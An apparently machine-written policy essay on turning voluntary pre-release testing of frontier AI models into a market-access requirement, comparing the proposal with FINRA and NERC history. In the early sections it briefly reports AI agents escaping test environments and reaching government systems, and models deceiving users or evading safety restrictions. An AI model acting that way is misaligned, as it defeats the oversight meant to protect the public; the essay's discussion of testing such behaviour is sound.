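# Making voluntary pre-release testing of AI models a condition of market access

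## Pre-release testing today and what making it mandatory would mean

Pre-release testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer offers it to outside users. US federal law lets developers decide whether to give a model to outside testers before releasing it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed changing this in two stages. Developers would first voluntarily submit their most capable models to a standards body, an organisation that writes the tests and criteria and may also run the tests. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This would be a market-access requirement, a condition that a product must meet before anyone may sell or offer it in a territory.

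Moving from the first stage to the second would turn a voluntary test into a legal requirement or a practical condition of doing business. Hassabis described this step in one sentence and did not say which law would create the duty, who would decide that the tests were ready, or what would happen if a model failed them.

### Frontier models and what testers look for

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has yet reached. A model can drop out of this category merely because competitors improve, and each law or proposal defines the category differently. Hassabis would define it by scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The federal framework of June 2026 counts only a model's ability in cyber operations. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes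 the Australian Government's plans, which so far refer only to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge and set no thresholds. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking could therefore be covered by one scheme and not another.

Frontier models are also harder to test than most products because they have no single intended use. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasted them with conventional tools built for one task in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Testers of a frontier model therefore have to choose which of its many possible uses to examine, and in practice they have concentrated on a few in which a mistake could hurt a great many people.

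Cyber capability is currently the most prominent of these. Testers assess how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, traced officials' concern to models' ability to find long-overlooked vulnerabilities in crucial systems. The same ability helps defenders, so the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, to let them strengthen their systems before wider availability. Biological and chemical testing assesses how much a model could help someone trying to make a weapon.

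Behavioural tests measure what a model does that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its users or working around its own safety restrictions, whereas capability tests measure what a person could do with the model. The Commons committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Some of this behaviour occurs before a model is released. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and a check just before release would miss those.

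### Who does the testing now

Developers do most of the pre-release testing. They run their own evaluations, pay people to attack their models to find faults, and publish safety assessments. As Business Standard observed in *US AI accord*, a company can therefore be both the maker and the main assessor of its technology.

Outside evaluators also test models. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models in partnership with the companies for three years. It hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

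The US federal testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

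According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. These listed duties do not include the power to delay or refuse a release.

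Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

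Developers frequently give the centre versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what the underlying model can do, including for someone who defeats the safeguards. But because the tested version differs from the public one, a high score for hacking does not by itself show whether the public version is too dangerous to release. A binding rule would have to specify which version a developer must submit and what the result means for the other.

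The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the first two agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre may still assess models from developers outside the agreements, but after release, as it did with GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so anyone can copy and run the model. An assessment after release can warn people, but no one can recall the copies already made.

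### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the new body be either a federally overseen public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by the firms it governs, that writes and enforces rules for them, usually under a government agency that can approve, change or overturn its decisions. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of the funding.

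The body would first choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and whatever its country of origin. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab" and would be encouraged to publish technical details of its models, keep strong internal security, vet key staff and fund safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expected these to include models from start-ups and universities. Because the body would keep updating the benchmarks, the level needed to qualify as "Frontier-class" would rise as the field advanced.

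Frontier Labs would then share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Read literally, this sets no minimum, so a developer who shared a model two days before launch would also have complied. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security. It would assess cyber and biological capabilities and other high-risk domains, and could look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety restrictions. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, dropping those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. At first it would write the tests in consultation with the developers, but eventually it would build its own held-out tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

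Hassabis wrote that once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass the assessment before it could be deployed in the United States. He added that the scheme could tighten further if events required, up to a coordinated slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

The proposal involves two standards. Benchmark thresholds, which measure general ability, determine which models must be tested. The testing protocol determines which models pass, and it should measure danger. Hassabis described the thresholds in some detail but gave no pass mark for the protocol. His list of things to assess also mixes grave matters with lesser ones, such as digital watermarks on AI-generated images and human-readable output for following a model's reasoning. These may be good practice, but it is far from obvious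 that a missing watermark should keep a model off the market, as the ability to help with a biological weapon might.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, TechCentral reported in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, though Elon Musk of xAI only called it a good starting point for discussions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic shared the aim but preferred to give a federal agency statutory authority to block unsafe models. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to start work before the end of 2026.

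### Executive Order 14409

The federal government had already set up its own voluntary process through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. As part of the benchmarking process, the Director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

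Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The two can also jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, whereas Hassabis counted back from the public release. A developer that used both processes might face the federal review first, then a limited release, and then the public launch.

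Section 3(c) is the clause that matters most for making testing mandatory. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. No agency can therefore cite section 3 as its authority to demand a licence, but the clause does not forbid a licence that rests on other authority. Section 5 of the same executive order leaves intact the powers that agencies already hold by law, and an executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a statute that makes testing binding.

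It is harder to establish how the framework works in practice. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

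There is some reason to take that description seriously. The Congressional Research Service listed among the administration's other approaches a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, apparently the episode TechCentral called the Fable 5 shutdown. A developer that has seen the government force a rival's model offline may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. Still, outsiders can't tell without the text whether the framework itself puts any pressure on developers to take part, and the order it is based on puts none. The Congressional Research Service saw the opposite risk in the voluntary design, that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, or that the review might be too short to find the danger.

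### The White House Accord

The second federal arrangement concerns companies' internal controls more than their individual models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of oversight. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the findings of both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

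Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. The National Law Review listed further omissions in the text. The Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, specifies no testing method, and does not require companies to publish the audit reports. It names no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not require a company to submit any particular model to anyone before release, so a signatory could comply with all four layers and still launch a model that no outsider had tested.

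The signatories left open the possibility of making these steps mandatory, writing near the end of the document, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the Accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Trump, however, continued to oppose federal legislation.

The companies' commitments gained deadlines on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.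 The deadlines make it possible to see whether a company has done what it promised, but a company that misses them faces no legal penalty.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a self-regulatory body derived from Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

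The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to follow-up reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

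Accounts differ on whether the Authority already exists, but it is best treated as a plan. OpenAI's statement and The Information's original report, the sources closest to the companies, describe a body in preparation, and no launch appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The plan for the Authority is also smaller than the one Hassabis published. He wanted federal oversight, as did the companies at first, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without government backing, the Authority could run the voluntary first stage and perhaps expel a member, but it would have no legal power to keep a model off the US market. Companies outside the group also object. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said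 the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

### Four degrees of compulsion

People who call for mandatory testing may have quite different duties in mind. Four arrangements need separate names:

- Voluntary submission: the developer decides whether to give testers access to the model.
- Duty to submit: the developer must give testers access before release, but may release the model whatever they find.
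- Duty to publish results: the developer must make the findings public, and may still release the model.
- Duty to pass: the developer may not release the model unless it meets a set standard.

People use "mandatory testing" to mean a duty to submit a model for testing, a duty to publish the results, or a duty to pass. Suppose testers would find that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks. If submission is voluntary, the developer can avoid that finding by not submitting the model. If submission is mandatory, the testers learn of the danger and can warn the government or the networks' owners, but the developer can still launch the model immediately. If the results must also be published, customers, insurers and journalists learn of the danger too and the developer has to face their reaction, but only a duty to pass stops the launch.

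Existing and proposed laws mostly fall short of that. On 10 November 2026, the Australian Government announced that it would legislate "mandatory" protections with significant penalties, including a duty on frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. This is closest to a duty to submit, but the announcement sets no pass mark and does not say whether the evaluation must come before release. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, rather than an outsider's test results, as Tam explained in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law when Tam wrote in November 2026.

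The stricter degrees also do not always include the weaker ones. A duty to pass a test requires the developer to submit the model to a tester in some form, but it does not require anyone to publish the results. If the government ever set a pass mark for its classified cyber benchmark, it could block a model without the public ever learning the score. Likewise, a developer can publish results from its own tests without submitting anything to an outsider. The Commons committee's list of gaps in British law has separate headings for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, pre-release safety evidence and the power to stop.

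Hassabis's plan goes straight from voluntary submission to a duty to pass. A legislature could instead require developers to submit their models without requiring the models to pass, and there is a practical argument for doing so at least for a time. Hassabis would make passing mandatory only after the tests are shown to work. While submission is voluntary, that evidence can come only from models that developers choose to submit, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so. Mandatory submission would give testers a fuller record for judging their methods before a failed test could keep a product off the market.

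## How brokers were brought under a compulsory self-regulator

Hassabis took FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, as his model. FINRA's predecessor opened in 1939 as a voluntary association under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. For most of the 44 years in between, brokers joined because staying out cost them money.

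A broker buys and sells securities for customers, and a dealer trades on its own account, though many firms do both. The association covered the over-the-counter market, meaning all securities trading outside a stock exchange.

### The Maloney Act

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and put the stock exchanges under its supervision. The Act covered the over-the-counter market in a single section, which gave the SEC broad power to register dealers and write rules for them. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Regulation of Over-the-Counter Markets* (1938), explained that Congress had kept the section short because little was known about these markets. Congress rewrote the section in more detail in 1936, after the SEC had a year and a half of experience.

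Meanwhile the industry had tried to govern itself. A 1933 statute let trade associations write legally binding codes of fair competition, and the investment bankers had one by 1934. The Supreme Court struck the statute down in 1935. The committee that had run the code carried on without legal backing, as McGowan recounted in *The NASD* (1974). Its successor, the Investment Bankers Conference, could not enforce any standard on a firm that objected. Membership was voluntary, and by 1938 the Conference had about 1,700 members, roughly a quarter of the 6,766 firms registered with the SEC.

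The SEC also had evidence that the market needed policing. In 1937 it sent a few attorneys and accountants to Cleveland, Detroit and the Pacific Northwest to look into complaints. Within months the inquiries led to 13 criminal convictions, indictments of 16 more people, and injunctions against 17 corporations and 41 other individuals. The House committee thought Congress could either greatly enlarge the SEC, with more branch offices and detailed legal rules for business conduct, or let associations of brokers do most of the policing under government supervision. The committee preferred the second option, partly to save public money and partly because associations could deal with conduct that was unfair to customers but not clearly illegal.

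The U.S. Congress passed the resulting law, the Maloney Act, as *Public, No. 719* (1938). It set the conditions on which a private association could register with the SEC, but did not create an association or require anyone to form one. Subject to any limits the SEC accepted, an association had to admit any broker or dealer in its field who had no record of serious misconduct. It had to give members fair representation and divide its costs among them equitably. Before punishing a member, it had to bring specific charges, hear a defence and give reasons. Its rules had to protect investors and could not fix prices or discriminate unfairly between dealers.

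The SEC gained several powers over any association that registered. A new rule took effect 30 days after filing unless the SEC disapproved it. The SEC could strike out an existing rule after a hearing, but it could rewrite rules only on four organisational subjects, such as disciplinary procedure and the choice of officers. It could remove an officer who wilfully failed to enforce the rules, or cancel the association's registration. A member could appeal to the SEC against a penalty, and the penalty did not apply until the SEC had decided the appeal.

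The Conference reorganised itself to meet these conditions, took the name National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), and registered on 7 August 1939. By the end of that year 2,616 firms had joined, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The drafters of the Act had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but no other broker-dealer association of this kind ever registered, so firms that disliked the NASD had no alternative association to join.

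### How the trade discount worked

The Maloney Act let brokers stay out of a self-regulatory association but made it expensive to do so. Dealers customarily sold securities to one another below the public price, so the buying dealer could resell at the public price and keep the difference. Section 15A(i) of the amended Exchange Act let an association deny non-members this discount by requiring its members to charge them the same price, on the same terms, as the general public. The House committee called this an economic sanction and wrote that such sanctions "would make possible effective discipline within the association".

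Suppose a dealer offers a bond to the public at $1,000 and to fellow members at $990. A member can resell it at $1,000 and earn $10. A non-member earns nothing at that price, and if it charges more, its customers can buy the same bond for less from a member. A firm that sells 5,000 such bonds a year would earn $50,000 before expenses as a member and nothing as an outsider. It should join unless the dues, record-keeping and loss of freedom together outweigh that income.

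The penalty depended on how many other firms had joined. If our outsider could buy half its bonds from other non-members at $990, it would lose only $25,000. Each firm that joined therefore left fewer cheap bonds outside the association and gave the remaining firms a stronger reason to follow. But a firm that seldom bought from members had little to gain by joining at any stage.

The discounts reserved for members of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) could be small. In 1939 a group of 67 underwriters and nearly 400 dealers sold $30 million of bonds for the Public Service Company of Indiana, and NASD members received a concession of a quarter of one per cent, or $2.50 on a $1,000 bond. The bonds sold slowly, and many dealers broke their agreements by cutting the price. The NASD punished them, but the SEC set the penalties aside in 1945 because the Maloney Act let the association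 deny the discount to outsiders but gave it no authority to enforce price agreements among its members.

The SEC Historical Society described the arrangement as government-sanctioned cartelisation, and the economics support this because members profited from a price their competitors could not get. As a safeguard, any honest competitor could join and get the same price. The SEC enforced this openness against the NASD itself. In 1942 the members voted to require most firms to hold at least $5,000 in capital, and the SEC refused to allow the rule because the Act was meant to include the whole industry. Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" of leading AI laboratories concerns the same danger, but no agency yet has the power to make such a group admit competitors.

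The discount partly worked. The NASD's first-year membership equalled about 39 per cent of the firms registered in 1938, compared with a quarter for the Conference. The number of registered firms may have changed in between, and some firms may have joined for reasons other than price. Many firms still stayed outside, and Congress eventually had to decide what to do about them.

### From direct regulation to compulsory membership

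The NASD also needed time to become a capable regulator. It began its enforcement programme in 1941 and soon found that visiting every member would cost too much, so it relied heavily on questionnaires. These missed excessive trading in customers' accounts and poor supervision of salesmen. By 1947 it had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year, but it did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962. An SEC study published in 1963 concluded that the association depended too much on volunteer committees and lacked professional management.

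Congress acted on that study in the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964*. Associations now had to set standards of training and experience for their members and could require examinations. The SEC had to set such standards for brokers who did not belong to an association. It could also write rules for their business conduct, on much the same subjects as an association's rules. Non-members had to pay fees to the SEC to cover the extra work they caused.

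From 1964, brokers had to choose between the NASD, a private regulator run by their competitors, and direct regulation by the government, and they paid for whichever they chose. Hassabis's plan has no such intermediate stage. An AI statute that copied the 1964 arrangement would require a developer to take its model to either the industry body or a federal testing centre. Companies that distrusted a body led by their largest rivals could use the federal centre instead, and members could leave the body if it treated them badly.

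*Public Law 94-29* (1975) overhauled the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organisations. According to notes to the U.S. Code, it brought the conditions for registering an association into line with those for a stock exchange. It also kept the clause on non-member prices but renumbered it.

*Public Law 98-38* (1983) made it unlawful for a registered broker or dealer to trade in most securities unless it belonged to a registered association or traded only on an exchange of which it was a member. The requirement took effect after six months, and the SEC could exempt firms or classes of firms.

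The new duty took up one sentence of the statute. Congress could be that brief because the association already had rules, examiners and a disciplinary system, and the SEC already had the power to correct the association. The SEC and the NASD had worked together to get the law passed. The SEC reported that year that its staff had been directly supervising and inspecting 600 over-the-counter firms, which now passed to the NASD. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the firms were already subject to similar rules.

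The last step came in July 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, and the combined organisation took the name FINRA.

### How supervision works now

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, registers their personnel and punishes violations. Under the U.S. Code section *Registered securities associations*, the SEC may register an association only if it can enforce its own rules and the securities laws on its members, so publishing good standards is not enough to qualify.

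When FINRA wants to change a rule, it must file the proposal with the SEC. Since 1975 the SEC has also been able to add to, delete from or strike out any of an association's rules on its own initiative, where previously it could rewrite only those on organisational matters. Approval can be slow. The NASD filed rule changes on 11 July 2005 to prepare for its separation from Nasdaq, and the SEC (2006) approved them on 30 June 2006. Those changes were unusually complicated, and many filings go faster. Still, if each quarterly test revision in Hassabis's plan counted as a rule needing approval, the supervising agency could still be considering one set of tests when the body wanted to replace it. A statute would have to say which changes need approval in advance, perhaps those to the pass mark and the list of dangers, and which the body may make alone.

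A firm or employee that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can reduce a penalty but not increase it. Under the 1938 Act, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspended the penalty, but under the current statute the penalty stays in force unless the SEC orders otherwise. If AI testing followed the 1938 rule, a developer whose model had failed its test could release it just by filing an appeal.

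Expulsion is the heaviest penalty. Before 1983 an expelled firm lost its trade discount and its standing with other firms. Today it also loses the right to do securities business with the public, because that business requires FINRA registration. The NASD used the penalty regularly even when it had less effect. In 1973 it expelled 61 firms and barred 183 individuals.

The law still does not require every broker-dealer to join FINRA. In April 2023 the SEC (2023) counted 64 registered broker-dealers that belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA. Some relied on an exemption that let them trade without limit for their own accounts away from their exchange, as the accountants' society TSCPA explained in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Exemption From National Securities Association Membership* (2023). The SEC narrowed the exemption that August, 40 years after Congress made membership compulsory.

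At the end of 2025 FINRA had 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of them small, and 639,723 registered representatives, who deal with customers on a firm's behalf, according to FINRA (2026). InvestmentNews reported in *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states* that 149 large firms employed about 82 per cent of representatives at the end of 2024. FINRA's money comes mainly from fees that members pay for regulation, users pay for data and services, and other regulators pay for contract work, according to its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026).

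The SEC's legal powers do not ensure that it supervises self-regulators well. In *Securities and Exchange Commission Oversight of Self Regulation* (1986), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that the SEC had found hundreds of violations by brokers that the self-regulators' examiners had missed. Between 1980 and 1984, the number of registered broker-dealers rose by 64 per cent while the SEC's oversight staff shrank by 9 per cent. GAO also found that the SEC had made little use of the sanctions Congress had given it in the 1970s, because it preferred to negotiate.

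### The failure over Nasdaq

The NASD's worst failure was in a market it owned. It had set up Nasdaq, the electronic system for quoting over-the-counter shares, and was also responsible for policing the dealers who set prices there. Those dealers, called market makers, quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the two, called the spread, was their profit margin.

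Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, but by an unwritten convention a dealer whose spread was 75 cents or more quoted only in even eighths, which are quarters of a dollar. The Justice Department explained in the Federal Register how this could stop a dealer from offering a slightly better price. If a dealer bidding $20 for a share was willing to pay $20.125, the convention kept the bid at $20, and an investor selling 1,000 shares received $125 less. The Department alleged that the convention was an agreement to fix prices that violated the antitrust laws.

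In 1994, two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, brought the problem to public attention by publishing evidence that dealers were avoiding odd-eighth quotations on many Nasdaq stocks, including Microsoft and Apple. The Justice Department opened its investigation shortly afterwards, according to the Federal Register (1996). The NASD had not acted on everything it knew. The SEC said that senior NASD executives had had evidence of collusion since 1990, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*.

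The SEC's own investigation took more than eighteen months, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and heard dozens of witnesses. The SEC (1996) concluded that the NASD had failed in its duty to oversee the market and the conduct of its market makers. It required the association to appoint professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases and to hire an independent consultant to report on its compliance. The NASD had already begun to move regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries. It later gave up Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006.

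This failure occurred under a supervising agency with full legal powers, 13 years after membership became compulsory. Compulsory membership had not corrected the conflict of interest and may have made it worse, since firms that distrusted the NASD could no longer choose direct supervision by the SEC instead. But outsiders could find the problem because they could study dealers' quoted prices. If an AI standards body kept all its test results confidential, outside researchers could not compare its decisions and notice that it had been lenient with its largest members. Some results on weapons or hacking would have to stay secret, so an outsider with clearance to see them would need to check the decisions based on them.

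### Where the comparison with AI fails

FINRA mostly supervises firms and how they treat customers. Its members can sell most securities without FINRA first approving them or testing whether they are safe. The Hassabis plan would require each frontier model to pass testing before release. The closest equivalent for brokers is the qualifying examination for sales staff, which the NASD administered 46,312 times in 1973. A candidate who fails cannot do the job. But examiners can test candidates on established rules, and a pass remains informative for a long time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* noted that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a one-time certificate does not work for systems that keep changing.

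An examiner could check Frontier Labs' security and staff vetting on regular visits, much as FINRA checks a broker's supervision of its sales staff. But the securities case offers little evidence that a self-regulator can decide whether a particular model may go on sale.

Congress chose self-regulation in 1938 partly because the SEC would have needed many more people to police 6,766 firms directly. This reason is weak for AI, because a government office could closely follow the six signatories of the White House Accord without a national network of branches. Expertise is a better argument for an industry body. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that people who can test frontier models validly are scarce and increasingly work in private companies. That is a reason to fund and staff the testing generously, but it does not by itself show that the companies should govern the tester.

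Discipline is also harder in a small group. An association with thousands of members can expel 61 in a year and carry on. If a body of six companies expelled one, it would lose much of its income and might remove a product that many businesses relied on, so its board would have good reason to hesitate. The other five would gain customers, so the expelled company could reasonably suspect their motives.

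An AI body also has nothing like the trade discount. Brokers bought securities from one another, so members could raise an outsider's costs by charging it the public price. Frontier developers mostly compete for customers and do not need to buy models from each other at wholesale. Pressure on a company that refused testing would have to come from elsewhere, such as large customers, insurers or suppliers of computing power. Rival developers that agreed to refuse business to an outsider would also face antitrust problems. The Maloney Act addressed this kind of problem by providing that section 15A would prevail over any conflicting federal law.

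The most serious difference is that the brokers' government regulator came first. The SEC had existed for four years before the Maloney Act and had already registered the firms, investigated some of them and acquired the power to write rules for them. It could correct the NASD from the start, and after 1964 it regulated the brokers that had not joined. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such agency above it. Even if Congress put an AI body under the SEC, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought could be reasonable, the SEC's experience is in finance. The AI body would also hold information that was itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever produced.

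Congress need not take 44 years to move AI developers from a voluntary system to a compulsory one, as it did with brokers. Much of that delay came about because the NASD's staff grew slowly and the SEC could cope with the firms that hadn't joined, and neither has to recur. But the 1964 arrangement worked only because the SEC could examine non-members itself. To offer AI developers the same choice, Congress would have to give the federal testing centre (CAISI) or another agency the authority to demand a model from any developer that didn't join, the staff to test it, and the right to charge for the work.

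## Industry bodies in other fields that gained legal force

As with brokers, private bodies' rules acquired legal force for the North American power grid, steam boilers, British film and video, and American hospitals. None of these cases depended on anything like the brokers' trade discount. The grid and boiler rules became law after disasters. The video law followed a press campaign, and hospital accreditation gained legal recognition when Congress created a health insurance programme.

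### The electricity grid

A power grid joins the lines and generators of many companies into one system, so a fault at one company can black out another's customers. This gave the companies a reason to agree on common practices before any law required it. In 1962 an informal committee of utilities began writing voluntary operating guides. After a 1965 blackout in the Northeast, and on the advice of the federal regulator of the time, the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, which is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

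In its early decades, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to First and Faugust's history of the organization, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025). Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC.

This became harder once electricity companies had to compete. A utility with a protected territory could pass the cost of trimming trees and training operators on to its customers, but a company competing on price could save that money and still use the grid its rivals maintained. In 1997 a panel of the Council recommended mandatory standards, an independent board and federal oversight, and a Department of Energy task force reached similar conclusions. The Council borrowed much of its new design from the SEC's system of self-regulatory organisations.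 In February 1999 its board approved a draft law, which trade groups for utilities, generators and large industrial customers supported. Several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across eight states and parts of Canada. More than 50 million people lost power, and the economic losses came to about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched power lines, and operators had lacked the alarms and training to react in time. The industry had finished drafting a law more than four years before the blackout, which created the political pressure to pass it. In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which included the industry's text almost word for word.

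### How FERC approves or returns a standard

The Act let FERC certify one private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. NERC's committees draft a standard and put it to a vote of industry stakeholders, where it normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. NERC then files the text with FERC. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". The standard has no legal effect until FERC approves it.

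FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it does not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC rather than rewrite it. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, and its regulations allow it to set a deadline. The SEC has more control over FINRA, whose rules it can amend directly. Barring FERC from writing standards leaves the drafting to people who know how to run a grid, though FERC has insisted that NERC explain its technical reasons if they are to be given weight.

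FERC's first review showed how much work it can take to turn voluntary guidance into law. NERC submitted 107 standards. FERC approved 83 and held the other 24 until it had more information. It also ordered changes to 56 of the approved standards, so it accepted only 27 of the 107 as they stood. A company that risks a fine needs to know exactly what a rule requires and who must follow it, whereas voluntary guidance can be less precise. The approved standards became enforceable in June 2007, and NERC worked on the changes afterwards.

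An AI standards body should expect similar rewriting when its testing protocol becomes law. Its supervising agency would find it harder to copy FERC's practice of enforcing a standard first and correcting it later, because a flawed test could keep a harmless model off the market, while a utility can usually comply with a poorly designed rule at some expense.

The corrections also took a long time. In 2007 NERC estimated that most standards would take 12 months and complicated ones 15. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15 per cent of the changes FERC ordered in its first review. Stakeholder votes caused part of the delay. In one project, stakeholders voted down drafts that FERC had told NERC to produce, which delayed the work indefinitely. FERC made NERC change its procedures. NERC's board can now hold a technical conference followed by a vote that needs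 only 60 per cent to pass, or have a draft written outside the usual process.

Between January 2007 and March 2016, FERC issued 819 instructions about standards, but First and Faugust counted only three standards, three interpretations and one definition that it had ever sent back. So in practice FERC has controlled NERC's work mainly by approving standards and ordering improvements. If an AI body revised its tests every quarter but made corrections at NERC's 2010 pace, it would issue about seven new versions before it finished correcting one.

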